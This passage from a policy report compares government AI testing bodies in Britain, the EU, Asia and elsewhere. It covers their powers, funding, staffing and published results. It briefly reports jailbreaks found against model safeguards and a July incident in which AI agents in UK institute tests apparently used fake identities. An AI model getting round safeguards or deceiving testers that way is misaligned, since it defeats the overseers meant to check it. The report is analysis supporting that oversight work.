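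The trends report's finding on safeguards has a similar problem. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across harmful biology requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later, a 40-fold rise in effort. Seven hours would stop a casual user, but not a determined group with the right skills, and once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. The comparison also covers only two models, and the institute found that safeguards varied a lot between developers and types of request.

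### What developers changed

The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the department's annual report. The best public evidence of how developers responded to its findings comes from the developers themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some of these reports had led to engineering fixes or better classifiers. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful requests from its filters, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards to block the whole class of attack.

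Both companies chose what to disclose and had a reason to show that they cooperate with governments. Their accounts are still specific enough to be believable, and they show that the institute can get safeguards fixed. There is much less evidence that it can affect larger decisions, and no developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of the institute's findings.

### What the institute publishes, and who decides

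The institute publishes its software, its research methods, trends across many models and some results for named models. It withholds the details of dangerous tasks, and its trends report doesn't name the models it compares. Omitting the names protects commercial secrets and probably helps keep developers willing to cooperate, but customers can't use the report to choose the safer product.

The institute's handling of the July incident is the strongest point in its favour. It published its first report on 4 August, a week after its staff noticed the problem. In the report, it named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved and admitted that its own design choices had "enabled the behaviour" to some degree, as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts. An agency that mainly wanted to protect itself or its suppliers would have said less. The institute's later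 disagreement with Anthropic is also reassuring, since it had only recently regained access to new American models when it published its analysis.

But ministers have the final say over a body inside their own department. On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. The next day he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). His office and the institute both posted it that day.

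The directors wrote that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These statements are expert judgements about the future rather than test results. They also suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, so they do not show whether the directors would publish a finding that embarrassed him.

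A 2007 law put the UK's official statistics under an authority that answers to Parliament instead of ministers. The AI Security Institute has no equivalent protection. Parliament could give it similar protection without granting it any power over companies, and could still let ministers withhold details that would help an attacker.

### Criticisms of the institute

The institute's narrower remit since 2025 leaves out bias and freedom of speech. It therefore won't look for harms such as someone losing a benefit because a model misjudges people with foreign names. The usual reply is that 100 specialists can't cover everything, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them even now. That is a good reason for the institute to specialise, provided that another body does the rest. The break-up of DSIT made this less certain. According to Koopman, ministers admitted in September that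 a few of the department's policy areas still had not been reassigned.

Critics also worry about staff who move between the institute and the laboratories. Leung used to work at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute needs their experience. Departures are at least as much of a concern as arrivals because the laboratories pay more, and a tester who hopes to double their salary at one next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The institute could easily keep staff off tests of a company once they start job talks with it.

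The July incident raised doubts about the institute's basic competence. Narayan told Parliament that established security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, including the institute's own. A body that advises others on controlling agents should already have been following those practices. The institute did stop the tests quickly and change its procedures.

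The most serious objection is that the institute can't stop a release. In October Narayan told developers that they should "not release the system" if they can't adequately control the risks, but he couldn't require this. In a speech the same day, he compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Britain now has capable AI inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

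Supporters reply that developers share more with a tester that can't punish them, and the record up to September 2026 supports this. The September interruption weakens the argument, because companies' willingness to share models no longer guaranteed access once their own government objected. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

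### Plans for a legal footing

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. Two years later the institute still had no legal power to make developers hand over a model.

The government's current plans are vaguer. Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In October the government said it would consider changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect essential services such as hospitals from AI risks, and would examine how to identify and report near misses. These measures could give the institute better information about incidents, but not a right to test models. Burnham's principles for a G20 agreement go further by including independent experts who check how developers manage risks,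 "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to Byrne. He described the principles as the start of a conversation.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a possible full system. Independent bodies such as the institute would test a model, using structured access and perhaps the model's weights, and a regulator would then decide whether to authorise its release. If the tests didn't show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Giving the decision to a separate regulator would let the institute remain a scientific body, though developers would probably become more guarded with it once its findings could block a product.

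A British law of this kind could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, and the market is large enough that most developers would probably comply. But the law wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations. If Washington had ordered companies to hold back models that they did want to sell in Britain, they would have had to delay the British launch or defy one of the two governments. A law would give Britain more leverage in such a dispute, but Britain would still need an agreement with the United States on when British testers get American models.

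Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute depend less on early access. They suggest it help set requirements for private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify, and do more research on ways to verify developers' claims. Both would use skills the institute already has, and neither requires an American company to share a model before release. But private firms would have the same difficulty getting access to unreleased models, so this work can supplement a right of access but can't replace it.

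## Evaluation bodies in the European Union, Asia and other regions

The UK institute has money and skilled testers but can't require a developer to hand over a model. The EU AI Office has that power, but its technical staff is small and it contracts out much of its testing. Singapore placed its institute in a university, Japan's institute serves about ten ministries and agencies, and China requires companies to test their chatbots before offering them to the public.

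### The EU AI Office: a regulator that buys in testing

According to the OECD, the European Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, about six months before the AI Act came into force, to give the EU its own technical expertise on AI. The office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. When its powers to demand access and impose fines took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Only China has comparable formal powers.

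Testing is a small part of the EU AI Office's job. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The other four mostly support research and the use of AI in fields such as robotics and health. The office therefore tries to help European AI companies grow and may also have to fine one of them. Keeping these roles in separate units reduces the conflict, but the units have the same management.

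Euronews (2025) reported that the office had about 100 staff in May 2025 and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year. It had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the safety unit had attracted researchers from Google and the UK institute but still had no head.

In 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Stan put the unit at 36 in July; vacancies might explain the difference. The compliance and safety units together had 71 people when enforcement began, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing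 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. About half of the office therefore worked on enforcing the law when enforcement began.

Contractors make up for part of the shortage. The office sought outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models through the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender. The work was worth €9.08 million, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* from the Future of Life Institute. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents.

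FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons lot, with SecureBio and the risk specialists SaferAI as partners. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year contract in which the group will first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how someone might misuse a model and what level of ability should cause concern. The group will then build tests around those scenarios and assess frontier models. Starting from the scenarios is sensible because the testers have to explain why a score would matter before they run the tests.

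The contractors' new tools will be private to the European Commission, according to its tender text. But some of the contractors also work for others. SecureBio (2026) says it had already won a contract to build biological tests for the US centre. A shared contractor can pass good methods from one government to another, but it can also give both the same blind spots. SecureBio also receives funding from some developers, which could count against it if the Commission wanted to appoint it for a formal evaluation.

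If all six contracts last three years, the Commission will spend about €3 million a year on them. The UK institute's allocation for 2025–26 was roughly 25 times as much, though it also had to cover salaries.

The office can also run models itself, as it did in the cyber strand of the agent exercise. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of a body that runs tests others designed. The office has published guidelines and a code of practice, but by early December 2026 it had announced no test results for a named model. Virkkunen answers to the European Parliament for the office's work, and companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Because the office may have to defend a test before judges, it has a good reason to test carefully that purely advisory institutes don't have.

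### Singapore: a university institute and a toolkit for companies

Singapore's institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, which opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology. The government made it the national AI safety institute in May 2024. It can't demand access to a model or block a product.

A separate government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does more of the work with companies. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to assess their own systems. Its software tests, for example, whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than another, and whether small changes to the input change the answer. A checklist covers matters that software can't measure, such as who is responsible when the system fails.

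AI Verify produces a report but sets no pass mark. Because companies test their own systems, customers also have to trust that they chose suitable data. The original software wasn't built for chatbots, so Singapore added Moonshot, the platform it later used in the joint testing exercises. A foundation whose leading members include Google, IBM and Microsoft manages the tools. These companies contribute useful expertise, but they also sell the kinds of systems the tools test.

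In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair had to decide what could go wrong with a particular product and how to measure it. The pilot's report, published that May, warned that organisations shouldn't expect to have suitable test data ready, and advised testers to examine the steps inside a system as well as its final answer. For example, a hospital's summary tool may produce a summary that reads well even if it has retrieved the wrong patient's notes.

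The report focused on methods and didn't give customers scores for comparing products. The organisations had also volunteered, and one whose product was likely to test badly would have had little reason to take part. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how to test AI products than of how safe they usually are. It also gave Singapore experience in testing finished products, which institutes that focus on frontier models mostly lack. A permanent version followed in July 2025.

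Singapore publishes results on general-purpose models mainly through the international network, whose three joint exercises it helped lead. It has also worked on regional risks. In late 2024, for example, it had people from nine Asian countries test models for biased answers in English and their own languages.

The institute answers to its university and public funders, and IMDA answers to the digital ministry. The government wants to attract AI businesses, which may be one reason it has preferred voluntary tools to compulsory tests.

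### Japan: one institute for many ministries

Japan and South Korea both placed their institutes inside existing public bodies. Japan's opened first, in February 2024, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which comes under the industry ministry. About ten ministries and agencies take part, including those for defence, policing, foreign affairs and education, along with several national research institutes.

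Japan's AI Safety Institute has no power over developers. Under the country's 2025 AI law, which promotes the technology, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no fines if they don't. Ministries keep the powers they already had, so a medical AI product may still need approval as a medical device.

Because the institute serves so many ministries, it has mostly produced methods that all of them can use. In September 2024 it published a guide to ten aspects of AI safety, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. A second guide explains how red teams can plan an attack, carry it out and report their findings. In 2025 the institute released open-source software for running safety tests.

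This arrangement lets each ministry add questions from its own field without having to invent its own method. But it leaves few staff for each subject. The institute had about 30 people in 2025, including managers and administrators, or about three for each of the ten subjects in its guide if they were divided equally. It has published much more about how to test models than about what particular models can do.

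In December 2025 the government said it would double the institute's staff and eventually aim for about 200, a number it based on the British institute. If the institute still publishes few results after it grows, its advisory mandate will seem a more convincing explanation than a lack of staff.

Answering to several ministries probably protects the institute from the whims of any one minister, but it also makes it harder to say who is responsible if the work falls short.

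### China: compulsory filing and many state institutes

China's strongest testing requirement is part of a filing system run by its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people before offering it to the public. In practice, this covers most general chatbots.

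A technical document from 2024 explains how to do the assessment. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including discrimination, copyright infringement and threats to state power. It must test the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The document also requires two collections of 500 or more questions, one that the service should refuse and one that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each collection, the service must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

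The two refusal rules work well together because a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. But the company can write the questions itself and knows the pass marks, so it could choose easy questions or keep training the model until it passes. Officials reportedly also put their own questions to a service, which would act as a small held-out test.

The regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The list names each service and its provider but gives no scores. No Western government tests nearly as many products. However, most of the 31 risks concern a service's output, and political content is prominent among them, so a chatbot could pass even if its underlying model were very good at finding software flaws.

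Other bodies, with different owners, do the research on such dangerous abilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, cite a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a risk management framework that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a consultancy. In 2025 several leading institutions formed an association to represent China in discussions with foreign safety institutes.

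Having several institutes gives China more than one opinion on a model. But the public record doesn't show whether their findings affect the regulator's decisions, or whether a model that did badly on a state laboratory's test would have trouble with its filing. The regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, so a company that thinks the regulator has judged its service unfairly is unlikely to get an independent hearing.

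China doesn't belong to the international network and took no part in its joint exercises. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Qiao and colleagues. The organization could eventually give China a place to run its own joint tests.

### South Korea, France, Canada, Australia, India and Kenya

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research body and planned to grow to about 30 staff. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a basis in law, which the UK institute lacks. The Act also places safety duties on developers of the largest models. The science ministry enforces those duties, so the institute can advise a regulator without acting as one. According to Adan and colleagues, the institute tested how a model's size and temperature affected the results in the agent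 exercise.

France created its institute in January 2025 without setting up a new legal body. The institute connects four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry. This arrangement quickly brought together people who already knew how to test things, but each still has another employer with its own priorities. France added new tests to two joint exercises and also tried different instructions for the automated judge.

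Canada splits its work between government and universities. In 2024 it announced C$50 million over five years, part of which pays for research through CIFAR, an independent research organisation. This may produce new ideas that a purely official body would miss. But universities can't easily replace a standing test team, because researchers choose problems that lead to papers, and rerunning last year's test on a new model rarely produces one.

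Australia's national science agency and its partners ran models in both 2025 joint testing exercises before the government announced an AI safety institute that November, with A$29.9 million in funding. This suggests that a country needs a capable team more than a new institution, though a permanent institute may help keep the team together once a project ends.

India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that works through universities and other partners. It belongs to a part of the national AI programme that received about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.4 million), or about 0.2% of the programme's total of more than 100 billion rupees. India hasn't joined the international network, and Adan and colleagues point out that no Indian institute took part in the agent exercise, even though it covered Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which the automated judges performed worst.

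According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing resources. Its work on Kiswahili is useful to anyone choosing a model for Kenyan users, because the two models' results in that language differed by up to 31 percentage points in the multilingual exercise.

Other African projects suggest that useful testing needn't be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a model needs in order to transcribe two African languages. The study used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. The project depended on a foundation grant, however, and all 12 African projects that Adan and colleagues examined relied on time-limited resources. A government could solve this problem for its own institute fairly cheaply by promising a small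 amount of computing every year, though tests of frontier agents would cost far more.

### The bodies side by side

The table includes the US centre and the UK institute for comparison. The funding figures aren't directly comparable, because some cover one year, others cover several, and a few include research unrelated to testing.

| Body | Mandate | Power over developers | Staff and money | Runs models itself | Main publications | Answers to |
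|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Security testing and methods | None | $10 million a year | Yes | Reports on Chinese models; draft guides | Commerce secretary |
| UK institute | Serious risks from frontier models | None | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million for 2025–26 | Yes | Trends, some results for named models, Inspect | Cabinet Office ministers |
| EU AI Office | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models; promoting AI | Can demand access, fine, and restrict models | Over 140 staff, about half in enforcement; €9.08 million for contractors | Yes, and through contractors | Code of practice and guidelines | European Commission; courts can review fines |
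| Singapore | Safety research; tools and trials for companies | None | S$50 million for the research centre | Yes | Joint test results, AI Verify, Moonshot | University and funders; digital ministry |
| Japan | Methods for about ten ministries and agencies | None | About 30 staff in 2025 | Yes | Guides and test software | Several ministries |
| South Korea | Safety research and testing | Held by the science ministry | About 30 staff planned at launch | Yes | Analyses in joint exercises | Science ministry |
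| China | Filing of public services; research at state institutes | Regulator can keep a service off the market | Spread over many bodies | Yes, at several institutes | List of filed services; benchmarks | Internet regulator and other state bodies |
| Canada | Safety research | None | C$50 million over five years | None recorded in joint exercises | Research and language analyses | Innovation department |
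| France | Coordinating four state bodies | None of its own | Staff of the four bodies | Yes | New tasks and analyses for joint exercises | Prime minister's security secretariat; economy ministry |
| India | Safety research through partners | None | About 205 million rupees for its part of the AI programme | Mainly through partners | Research projects | Information technology ministry |
| Australia | Testing and advice to regulators | None | A$29.9 million | Yes, at first through the science agency | Contributions to joint exercises | Industry department |
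| Kenya | Testing suited to local uses | None | Permanent team; no dedicated computing on record | None recorded in joint exercises | Fraud tasks and Kiswahili analyses | Kenyan government |

### How *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* grades countries

Qiao and colleagues attempted a much broader comparison for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, in November 2026. They graded 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern advanced AI, using public documents available up to 31 August. The comparison doesn't cover Kenya or grade the EU as a whole, though EU laws count towards the grades of France, Germany and Italy.

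Each indicator consists of several yes-or-no facts, which together place a country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Qiao and colleagues don't combine the indicators into a national score, and they ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

Testing was one of the weaker areas. Fewer than 40% of the countries (nine at most) reached tier S or A for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety auditing. About a fifth did so for controls on how developers deploy models. Rich countries did better overall, but the lowest income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so a single country can change the group's results by a third.

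The grades are less informative about government testing than they first appear. For red teaming, the indicator uses four facts:

1. A domestic organisation has published red-team results for a specific model or system.
2. The country has arrangements for assessing safety before release.
3. A domestic organisation has published tests of whole systems or agents.
4. Official guidance on testing methods exists.

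A country reaches tier B with the first fact alone, so one company's report on its own chatbot is enough. A country with only the third and fourth facts gets a C, even if its government has published excellent tests of agents and a guide to repeating them. Most people would probably say the second country is better at testing.

A country gets an A for the first and third facts together, and company publications can supply both. It could therefore get an A even if its government has never run a model. This makes the grade a poor measure of what the government can check for itself, though the grading makes sense if the aim is to describe the whole country's expertise.

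The method also gives no credit for secret work, because the researchers record a "no" when they find no public evidence of a fact. But it can give a country credit for work that has since stopped. The records of government actions go back to January 2024, so reports the US published before it halted publication in June 2026 would still count. And since each fact is recorded only as present or absent, a careful test on thousands of questions counts the same as a sloppy one on 50.

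Qiao and colleagues have a stake in the results. Zeng leads the Beijing institute whose members helped write the report and whose benchmark it cites, and China is one of the countries graded. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, the third co-lead, is at the University of Cambridge, and the report publishes its criteria in full, so anyone can check them. The criteria don't obviously favour China. For instance, countries get credit under several indicators for taking part in joint evaluations, which helps members of the international network, and China isn't a member.

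The grades are useful as a guide to which laws, programmes and publications exist, but not to how well the testers work.

### Which designs go with more published testing

Evaluation bodies with legal power over developers have so far published fewer results on what models can do. The EU AI Office has strong powers but hasn't reported on a named model, and China's regulator publishes a list without scores. The UK institute, the US centre and Singapore's institute have no power over developers and have published much more. This may be partly because regulators have to protect companies' legal rights and keep possible cases confidential. The EU's powers were also only four months old in December 2026, too short a time to judge them.

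Funding explains some of the differences. The UK institute has by far the largest known budget for testing and has published the most varied work. But Canada's C$50 million and Singapore's S$50 million are worth roughly the same, and Singapore ran models in all three joint exercises while Canada isn't known to have run any. Singapore had concentrated people and software in one place, whereas Canada's funding went to a wider range of research. That seems a plausible explanation, though Canada may have chosen its role.

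Spreading the work over several bodies doesn't seem to prevent testing, as Australia and France show, but it may affect the kind of work done. Japan's institute, which has many ministries to satisfy, has mainly written guides, and France has mainly added tasks to exercises that others led.

Design and output match most closely on software. The UK and Singapore supplied the two platforms for the network's pilot and are also the only members that helped lead all three exercises. If two of the ten members had been picked at random to supply the software, the chance of picking this pair would have been 1 in 45, or about 2%.

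However, looking at enough features makes a coincidental match likely, as it does when comparing models on many benchmarks. With 20 unrelated features, each shared by two members, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 36% (1 − (44/45)^20). Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an institute that leads an exercise is likely to use its own software.

The institutes' age is another possible explanation. The four that led at least one exercise, in the UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore, were all among the first to open. They had more time to hire people and write software, and they could help set up the exercises before some other members had a working team. Their countries also differ from the rest in wealth, ties to AI companies and use of English.

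Twelve bodies are too few to separate all these influences. Six yes-or-no design features, such as whether a body has legal power or its own computing, allow 64 combinations, so most of them have no example. The bodies also produce different things, and there is no agreed way to weigh guides against an evaluation of a frontier model.

Following a single body through a change would give better evidence, because its country and history stay the same. Researchers could study Japan's body as it carries out its plan to grow from about 30 people to 200, or the AI Office before and after its first formal evaluation of a model. AI models will also change during that time, so researchers would need to compare the body with a similar one that hadn't changed.
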